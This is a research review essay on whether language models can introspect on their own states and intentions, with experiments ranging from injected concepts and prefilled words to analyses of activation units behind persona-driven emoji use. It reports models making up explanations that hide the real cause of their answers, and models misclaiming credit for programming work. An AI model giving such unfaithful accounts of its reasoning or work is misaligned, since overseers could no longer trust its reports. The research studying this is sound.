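*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that when irrelevant features of a prompt swayed models' answers, the models made up other explanations. In 2025, Anthropic warned of the same problem in reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Even without hints planted in the prompt, a model may answer yes both when asked whether one thing is larger than another and when asked the reverse, with a different argument each time.

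Reasoning models seem to give more faithful explanations than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, mentions a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one exam. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also found reasoning models more faithful, but not entirely so.

*Lie to Me* also describes a more direct test, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reword it or add a mistake. If the final answer stays the same after they add a mistake to a crucial step, that step probably wasn't producing the answer. This test only works on reasoning that comes before the answer. The models in the emoji study answered first, so nothing they said afterwards could have produced the emojis. A later explanation can still be true, but only if the model has some access to what happened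 earlier.

### Models that describe their own training

Models can accurately describe some habits that fine-tuning has given them. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky decisions, then asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries (described in Lindsey, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). The models described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training had shown them only examples of the behaviour and no descriptions of it.

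Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated weights, which set how much each feature of an option counted. For a flat, price might count twice as much as location. The models could report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Because the weights were random, the accurate reports couldn't have come from general knowledge.

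It's less clear how the models do this. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that such reports may come from a model's stored knowledge about itself, without it monitoring the decision as it happens. Similarly, a person can know that she is impatient without noticing her impatience affecting a particular decision.

An even simpler explanation is possible for the risk-seeking models. Lindsey reports that another group gave a model the risk-seeking habit by training only a single vector, added to its activations, and that the model could still describe the habit. Lindsey takes this as a sign of introspection, but a vector that pushes a model towards risky choices might also push it towards the word "risk" when someone asks it to describe itself. Similarly, an extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 might call itself outgoing only because it describes everything that way.

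A researcher could test this kind of self-knowledge on the emoji habit. The persona answers contained no emojis, so a tuned copy that correctly reported using them could not be repeating something from those answers. Mistral's five copies used emojis at very different rates, so the researcher could ask each copy, in a fresh conversation, what share of its answers contain one, and check whether the estimates rank the copies correctly. Random guesses would do so once in 120 times.

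Even if a model described its own behaviour perfectly in a test, that would not show that it behaved that way on purpose. Many people know that they say "um" a lot, but few do it for a reason.

### The inserted-word experiment

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a model can report on a particular internal state at a particular moment. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The influence must also stay inside the model, so inferring the state from its own output doesn't count. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not just produce a word that the state makes likely. Lindsey doesn't demonstrate this last condition directly. The token-listing test fails the requirement that the influence stay inside the model,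 because the text is in the model's context.

Lindsey controlled the internal state with concept vectors, which work much like persona vectors. The vector for "bread" is the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 other words. Injecting the concept means adding this vector to the activations while the model reads something else.

In his best-known test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported one.

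The inserted-word experiment is closer to the question about the emojis, because it asks a model whether it meant to say something. It has four steps:

1. The model reads an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, and must say at once what word it thinks of.
2. The experimenter writes the reply in the model's place, using an unrelated word such as "bread".
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically reply that it was an accident.
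4. The experimenter repeats the conversation, but injects the concept of bread while the model reads the original sentence. Now the model often accepts "bread" as its own choice.

The visible text is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the altered activations. Lindsey tested 50 sentence-word pairs and measured how often the model called the word an accident. Injecting the matching concept lowered that rate significantly at layers slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. The 20% success rate comes from the injected-thought test. That test worked best at a different layer, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

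As a control, Lindsey compared injecting the matching concept with injecting a random one, to check that the effect wasn't due to interference in general. Injecting the matching concept after the inserted word, while the model read the question about that word, didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

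Lindsey's interpretation is that the model predicts its own reply while reading the sentence, and that the activations holding this prediction remain available later. When someone asks whether it meant to say "bread", the model can compare the word with the stored prediction instead of working out again what it would have said. Lindsey calls these predictions "intentions" because a chatbot's predictions about its own replies determine what it says.

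When Opus 4.1 accepted the inserted word as intended, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it then withdrew that reason as too strange. Its claim that it had meant to say the word depended on an earlier internal state, but its explanation left out the real cause, which was the injection. If models that use emoji behave the same way, their statements about whether they meant to use an emoji could deserve more trust than their statements about why.

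### What later studies found

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a similar experiment on an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote "Haggis is" as the start of its reply. After the model finished the answer, they asked it whether someone else had written the beginning.

As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. Before the swap, in five subjects, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the verdict that its reply had been started for it. After the swap, this probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the other. In the reverse experiment, the model chose its own topic, and in all eight subjects tested a swap could make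 it wrongly deny that the answer was its own. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model seems to compare the question with the answer only when it needs a verdict.

This doesn't quite show that the model consulted an intention. The numbers stored for "Describe haggis" represent the request as well as any plan the model formed on reading it. A model that finds a request for haggis there should accept an answer about haggis whether or not it had planned one. Lindsey's original experiment has a milder form of the same problem, because injecting "bread" might make the sentence about the painting seem related to bread. The model's ability to copy out the sentence shows that the words survived the injection, but their meaning may still have changed.

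Without any injection, recent models sometimes recognise text that someone else has put into their replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbusters. Where a model had a stable preference, they inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned its own text. With the most effective prompt, it identified 95% of insertions in its reasoning.

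What a model said about whether it had written a text often didn't match what it did next. When the researchers inserted the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 said in 28% of cases that the text wasn't its own but kept to the inserted preference. In another 12% it returned to its usual preference without recognising the insertion. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models denied writing a text, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual one. A model might therefore deny writing an emoji because it looked out of place, without consulting any earlier plan.

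On a set of longer programming tasks, models' answers about which work was their own also partly reflected a tendency to take credit, caution and accidental clues. Gemini and GPT-5.2 claimed successful work more readily than failed work, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by mistake.

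Most published criticism concerns the injected-thought test. Singh and colleagues point out that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model detected. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B frequently reported these concepts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, the models couldn't reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection.

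This criticism is weaker against the inserted-word experiment. A general sense that something is wrong should make a model more likely to call "bread" an accident, but the matching injection makes it less likely to do so.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reproduced the injected-thought result in two very large open models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in trials without an injection. But they named the right concept in at most 14% of answers at any layer, and when Qwen named a wrong one, the answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. At one injection setting, Qwen also claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands.

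Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell something is unusual without knowing what it is, and then guess. They compare this with the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's classic account of human introspection, in which people detect something real about their own minds and make up the details.

Other replications disagree with one another. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a small test with two concepts, reached the opposite conclusion about one of the same models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in several open models, but the prompt's effect was inconsistent. Giving Llama-70B a document about introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document helped a smaller Qwen model. The forum post *Introspection or entropy* measured how much an injection pushed models towards answering "yes" to questions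 about injected thoughts, then subtracted how much it did so for factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The average difference was about zero, although individual models showed large effects.

Together, these studies make it likely that some large models can check a reply against an earlier internal state, though unreliably. They give much less reason to believe a model's account of what that state was or why it arose.

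### Running the experiment on emojis

Nobody seems to have tried the inserted-word experiment on persona-tuned models. It would probably need a larger model than those in the emoji study. G. and Lindsey measured how much more confidently models continue their own text than other models' text, as a sign that they recognise their own. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

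A researcher could train a conscientious persona into a model of that size and confirm that it uses no emojis. The researcher would then add a smiling face to the end of one of the model's responses and ask whether it meant to include it. If the model usually answered no, the researcher would repeat the conversation while injecting the concept of a smiling face as the model read the question. A switch to yes would show that the model's answers about whether it meant to use emojis depend on its earlier activations, as they seem to for "bread".

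A more interesting version would inject extraversion instead. If that also made the model accept the emoji, and an equally strong injection of another trait didn't, extraversion would be enough to make the model treat a smiling face as something it had been about to write. This would link the trait to the emoji through the model's judgements, without a prompt that names the trait.

But a habit would pass this test too. If the extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 puts a smiling face after every cheerful sentence out of habit, it still predicts the face before writing it. A check against that prediction will count the face as intended in Lindsey's sense, which covers anything a model was about to say. The experiment doesn't vary what the emoji conveys, so it can't separate habit from deliberate expression.

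Suppose a note says that the reader's screen can't show emojis, so they would convey nothing. A copy that uses emojis for what they convey should then say it didn't mean to include a smiling face that was inserted into its answer, while a copy that uses them only out of habit should still say it did. A simpler way to tell the two apart is to let the copy finish the answer and see whether it adds an emoji. But asking also shows whether the copy's verdicts match its behaviour. If they matched across many such notes, there would be some reason to believe the copy in cases where its behaviour fits both explanations.

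## Can measurements inside the model show intention?

A model's answers about its own behaviour can be wrong, so Jain and colleagues also examined activations. In each of the two models that used emojis, they found one very active unit and concluded that fine-tuning had specialised it for emojis. For Mistral, there is a more ordinary possible explanation, unrelated to emojis or personality. Other researchers have gone further by deliberately changing activations. Their experiments show more about how a model produces a personality, but not whether it intends to convey one.

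### The most active unit

Jain and colleagues gave the models 17 prompts and recorded activations in the deepest layer, just before the model computes probabilities for the next token. Their main prompt was the friendly message about a busy day, this time with a smiling face near the end. They also tried other emojis, and three sentences typical of each trait. For each prompt, they looked for the unit with the largest activation. (A unit here is one numbered position in a list of activations. They call it a neuron.)

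In the original Mistral, the largest activation was 5.09, in unit 2524. After fine-tuning, it was above 20, in unit 2070, for all five personas. In LLaMA-2, unit 1512 had the largest activation both before and after fine-tuning. Its activation rose in the extraverted and neurotic copies, which used the most emojis, and fell below its original level in the agreeable and conscientious ones. The researchers saw no comparable unit in LLaMA-3, which used no emojis.

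Changing the emoji in the prompt didn't change which unit came first, and Jain and colleagues took this to mean that the unit handles emojis in general. But the same units also came first on sentences without emojis, such as "I guess I should learn more about it." The researchers suggest the units have a broader role in expressive language. They may, but a unit that comes first on every text tried could equally have no special connection with expression.

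The activations also match emoji use poorly. Unit 2070 ranked first in every Mistral copy, although the open copy used emojis about five times as often as the agreeable one. In LLaMA-2 the activations seem to match emoji use better, but they conflict with the probabilities the researchers calculated for nearly the same message. Unit 1512 was less active in the agreeable and conscientious copies than in the original model, yet both copies gave the smiling emoji a higher probability. If the unit promotes emojis, something else must have more than offset its lower activity.

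Another problem is that the main prompt already contained an emoji. The recording therefore shows how the models responded to reading one, which may differ from what leads them to write one.

Size is also a poor guide to influence. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, write the score that a model gives to a possible next token t as

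score of t = Σ cᵢuₜᵢ

where cᵢ is the activation of unit i in the last layer and uₜᵢ is a fixed weight that connects the unit to that token. Suppose unit 2070 has an activation of 20 and its weight for the smiling face is 0.001. It adds 0.02 to the emoji's score. A unit with an activation of only 0.5 and a weight of 0.2 adds 0.1, five times as much. And even a large addition makes the emoji more likely only if the competing tokens gain less. Jain and colleagues report no calculation of this kind, and they didn't switch either unit off to see whether the emojis stopped.

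### A unit that is large on ordinary text

Most activations in a hidden state are small, but a few can be enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a short text produces about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

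Massive activations occur in the same few units whatever the text. In Mistral-7B, the unit is number 2070. Sun and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B have massive activations in largely the same places, with largely the same values, as the base models.

The size of massive activations hardly depends on the text either. Over 100 long texts, the largest one in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced where these activations come from. In their main example, Qwen3-4B, a massive activation appears suddenly at one early layer, and later layers pass it on almost unchanged. From that layer on, the hidden state containing it points in nearly the same direction for quite different inputs.

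Sun and colleagues tested what these activations do in LLaMA-2-7B by setting four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the calculation continue. The model could no longer predict text, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, no better than guessing. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no damage. When the researchers instead set the massive activations to their average values, which removed any information specific to the text, accuracy was 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but hardly on how they vary with the text.

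Sun and colleagues connect these large, constant activations, called massive activations, with attention, the step in which each token collects information from earlier ones. The shares of attention must add up to one, even when there is little useful information to collect. Tokens with massive activations attract most of the attention and contribute nearly the same thing each time, so the model in effect adds a constant. When the researchers trained a small model with a built-in place for such a constant, it developed no massive activations.

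The Mistral unit that Jain and colleagues describe as specialised for emoji, unit 2070, has the same number as a unit already known to have very large activations on ordinary text. If both papers number the same list of 4,096 activations, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since a unit picked at random would match about once in 4,000 times. If they are the same unit, that would also explain why unit 2070 came first for every persona, emoji and sentence.

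### How far the match goes

The match comes from comparing two papers, neither of which discusses it. It is an observation, not a published refutation, and it leaves some things unexplained.

Jain and colleagues don't say whether their units are entries in the hidden state, as Sun and colleagues' are. "Neuron" often refers instead to an activation inside a layer's feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Mistral has 14,336 of those per layer, and number 2070 among them would have no connection with the massive activation. But both Mistral units that Jain and colleagues name have numbers below 4,096, the size of the hidden state. Two random picks from 14,336 would both be that low only 8% of the time, which is mild evidence that the units belong to the hidden state.

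LLaMA-2 doesn't match, because its known massive activations are in units 1415 and 2533, not 1512. The choice of token might explain the difference between the models. In LLaMA-2-7B, massive activations occur only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, whereas in Mistral they can also occur at other punctuation marks. The message about the busy day ends with its second full stop. If Jain and colleagues recorded activations there, they could have seen Mistral's massive unit but not LLaMA-2's. They don't specify the token, so this is a guess.

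Massive activations also shrink in the last few layers, where Jain and colleagues made their recordings. A value of 20 is well below Sun and colleagues' threshold. If unit 2070 is also massive in the untuned Mistral, it isn't clear why unit 2524 ranked first in that model.

Fine-tuning may have disturbed the shrinking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unit 2070 has a value of 300 before the last layer and that the layer adds −297, leaving 3. If persona training weakened the layer's contribution by 6%, to −279, the unit would end at 21 and overtake unit 2524 in every persona copy, even if it had nothing to do with emojis. Comparing unit 2070 layer by layer in the original and tuned models would test this.

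Large activations in the last layer can also arise for another reason. Macocco and colleagues studied what they call outlier dimensions, units whose last-layer activations are unusually large for at least half of all inputs. Mistral-7B has 28 of them. Setting all 28 to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 46.6% to 41.9%, while removing the same number of random units changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points in any model. The outlier dimensions mostly make very common tokens such as "the" and "a" more likely, regardless of context, and other units outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

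Macocco and colleagues don't give the numbers of the 28 units, so unit 2070 could be one of them, but we can't tell. They didn't study LLaMA-2-7B. Sun and colleagues did, and found ten units with large activations for many tokens. Unit 1512 could be one of the ten, but 1415 and 2533 are not. The case against an emoji specialist in LLaMA-2 therefore rests on the activations themselves, not on a match with a known unit.

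### What correlation, decoding, ablation and steering can show

Researchers have four common ways to connect activations with behaviour, and each supports a different kind of claim.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Records an activation and compares it with the behaviour | The two occur together | Whether one affects the other |
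| Decoding | Trains a simple classifier to read a trait from hidden states | The hidden states contain information about the trait | Whether the model uses that information |
| Ablation | Removes or neutralises an activation | The behaviour depends on it in this setting | Whether it has anything to do with this behaviour in particular |
| Steering | Pushes activations in a chosen direction | The push is enough to produce the behaviour | Whether the model normally produces it that way |

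The emoji study's analysis is correlational. It is also limited because it selected units by size rather than by how closely they tracked the emojis.

Ablation would be the obvious next step, but the result depends on what replaces the activation. If a researcher set unit 2070 to zero early in the network, Mistral might well stop using emojis because it had stopped writing sensible text. Anyone who counted only emojis would mistake the unit for their cause. Zeroing the unit in the last layer could instead make emojis more likely by making common words less likely. When Macocco and colleagues removed Mistral's outlier dimensions, the model predicted a wider range of tokens, 7,098 instead of 6,334, because those dimensions had been making common words more likely.

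A fairer test would set unit 2070 in the open copy of Mistral to its value in the original model and change nothing else. The open copy used emojis in 185 of 200 answers. If the count fell to 10 and the answers otherwise read the same, the unit would be necessary for the habit. If the count stayed near 185, that would suggest the extra activation is a side effect of training, although another route to the same output may take over when a researcher blocks the first.

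### Changing a personality from the inside

Other studies have looked for the causes of a personality more directly, and they find them spread over many units. In *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2025), Deng, Tang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the model that never used emojis. They gave it about 36,000 prompts per trait, each with a question and a description of someone at one end of the trait, such as an extravert or an introvert. For every feed-forward neuron, they calculated how often it was active in each role:

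δ = share of extraverted tokens − share of introverted tokens

A neuron that is active on 60% of the tokens in extraverted answers and 35% in introverted ones has a δ of 0.25. Deng and colleagues kept the neurons with a δ above 0.10 or below −0.10, which came to around 20,000 for each trait, or about 4% of the model's feed-forward neurons.

To make the model extraverted, they switched off the introverted neurons and increased the activation of the extraverted ones by an amount that grew with δ. At a δ of 0.25, the increase was about equal to the level that the neuron normally exceeds on only 5% of tokens, and at 0.10 it was about half that level.

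Switching neurons worked almost as well as training. ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5 for each end of a trait, so the highest possible total was 10. On average, switching scored 9.43, LoRA fine-tuning 9.61, a prompt containing a single adjective 8.39, and a longer prompt 9.43. Five human judges ranked the switched answers slightly above the fine-tuned ones overall. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, switching beat both prompts on extraversion, neuroticism and openness, but the short prompt did better on the other two traits.

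Increasing the activity of the neurons linked to neuroticism also lowered LLaMA-3's scores on general benchmarks and made its explanations sound anxious and unsure. This is some evidence that a model's personality can involve more than word choice, although the intervention changed 20,000 neurons, which is enough to produce several separate effects.

A personality is easier to detect in a model's hidden states than to change. In *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025) told 11 models to answer questions in an extraverted, agreeable or neurotic way. They then trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at each layer and measured how much those states reduced its uncertainty about which personality the prompt requested. With three equally common personalities, the maximum reduction is about 1.10 on their scale. In LLaMA-2-7B-chat,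 the reduction averaged 0.45 in the first four layers, 1.01 in the ninth to twelfth, and 1.10 near the end, so the deeper layers separated the personalities almost perfectly.

But the prompt had named the personality, so a classifier could succeed by detecting traces of the instruction, whether or not those traces affected the answer. The researchers therefore used the classifiers to change the hidden states. At each layer and for every new token, they pushed the state just far enough for the classifier to assign it to a different personality. When the prompt asked LLaMA-2 for an agreeable answer, this produced a neurotic one 45% of the time. When the prompt asked for a neurotic answer, it produced an agreeable one only 2% of the time. A classifier can therefore identify a trait almost perfectly from the hidden states even when pushing them across the classifier's boundary rarely changes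 what the model writes.

One of their examples resembles the emoji case. They asked LLaMA-3.1 for an extraverted opinion of Murano, the Venetian island, and pushed its hidden states towards neuroticism. The model's answer described the island as the epitome of Venetian anxiety and included a sigh, a gulp and two shudders as stage directions. They hadn't asked for stage directions, and their classifiers only sorted hidden states by personality. Pushing a model towards a trait can evidently also bring out expressive habits. A single example can't show how often this happens, and the model might have produced the shudders only because it had already written a sigh.

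Feed-forward neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers use a sparse autoencoder instead. Courtis and Hu (2026) applied one to an 8-billion-weight model in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*. They had the model write 12,000 social media updates with varying levels of the five traits, and found the features that differed most between high-trait and low-trait updates. Then they strengthened one group of features, weakened the other, and asked people which of two texts showed more of the trait.

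A comparison counted as a success only if the judges picked the steered text more than 80% of the time. By that standard, steering succeeded in 98% of cases for conscientiousness, 95% for neuroticism, 65% for extraversion, 58% for agreeableness and 30% for openness. The best setting for extraversion used only 13 features, nine to strengthen and four to weaken. Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. Courtis and Hu caution that they changed linguistic patterns associated with a trait, not necessarily the trait itself in the psychological sense.

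Nobody seems to have used these methods on the emoji models, but they could show whether the trait causes the emojis. Lowering extraversion also makes the words less cheerful, however, and there would be fewer emojis after duller words anyway. A researcher could avoid this problem by giving the extraverted copy of LLaMA-2 a finished sentence, such as "I absolutely love Lisbon!", and lowering the activations for extraversion only at the final exclamation mark, so that the words are the same with and without the change. If the probability of an emoji fell from, say, 0.9 to 0.2, and an equally large change to the activations in a random direction left it near 0.9, the trait would be affecting the emoji directly. The test would work equally well with a persona vector or a set of neurons.

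That would still be compatible with involuntary expression. These studies all manipulate something that makes a kind of text more likely, but none tests whether the model represents a result that it is writing to achieve.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The best internal evidence of such a representation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, in which someone sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A model that writes one token at a time could instead have looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

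The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The interventions changed the words before the ending as well as the ending itself, so the early activation helped to shape the whole line rather than only predicting what would come.

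This is much closer to intention than a large activation in unit 2070. The feature represents something the model hasn't yet written, it persists while the model writes other words, and those words depend on it. That is a small version of the commitment that Bratman's account requires. When the model could no longer use "rabbit", it completed the rhyme with "habit" instead. Similarly, a model that used emojis to seem outgoing should find another way to seem outgoing when it can't use them.

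The "green" result complicates the comparison, though. When the researchers put "green" in place, the model wrote towards it even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Someone who had picked "rabbit" for the rhyme would presumably notice that "green" had spoiled it. So the experiment gives good evidence that the model aims at a particular last word, but weaker evidence that it chooses the word for the rhyme.

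The study also does not show that the model has any concern for a reader. Couplets in the pretraining text rhyme, so a model can learn to select a rhyming word early simply because this helps it predict the rest of the line. Such planning can be habitual, as when a pianist's fingers prepare for the next chord of a familiar piece. The model studied was also larger and more capable than LLaMA-2-7B, so the result may not apply to the smaller model.

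Emojis need less planning than rhymes. A smiling face can follow a cheerful sentence without any preparation, and people often add one as an afterthought and mean it, so failing to find an emoji represented in advance wouldn't count against deliberate expression. Finding one would be more informative. A researcher could look for a smiling-face feature at the start of an answer, replace it with a worried-face feature, and see whether the sentence became gloomier. If it did, the model would be choosing words to suit an emoji it had already selected, which would rule out the simple explanation that the cheerful words lead to the emoji.

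### Looking for the reader inside the model

Evidence that a model plans to write a smiling face doesn't show that it plans to seem outgoing. To connect the two, an experiment would have to change what the model represents about the reader while changing its other activations as little as possible.

A researcher could use the note about a screen that can't show emojis to find a direction for "the reader can't see emojis". As with a persona vector, they would compare the extraverted copy's hidden states when it is given that note and when it is given the harmless one about a blue background. They could then add this direction while the copy answers ordinary questions without a note. If emojis became rare and the wording became warmer to compensate, the copy's use of emojis would depend on whether it represented the reader as able to see them.

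Unlike the purely behavioural test, this one would include nothing in the text that resembles a request to leave emojis out. However, the direction might still represent such a request, since the copy could have processed the note as one. To check, the researcher could add the direction and ask the copy what the reader's screen will show. If the answer changed along with the emojis, the direction would represent at least something about the reader. If only the emojis changed, the direction would probably represent just an instruction to omit them.

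Internal experiments can also help with the problem of Davidson's climber, because a researcher with access to the activations can block parts of the route to an act. Suppose adding the direction for "can't see emojis" lowers the emoji rate and also changes a separate representation of how outgoing the reader will find the writer. The researcher could add the direction again while holding that representation at its usual value. If the emoji rate stayed high, the direction would have to work by changing the expected impression on the reader, as it should if the copy uses emojis to create that impression. If the rate fell just as far as before, the copy would be responding to the screen by some other route.
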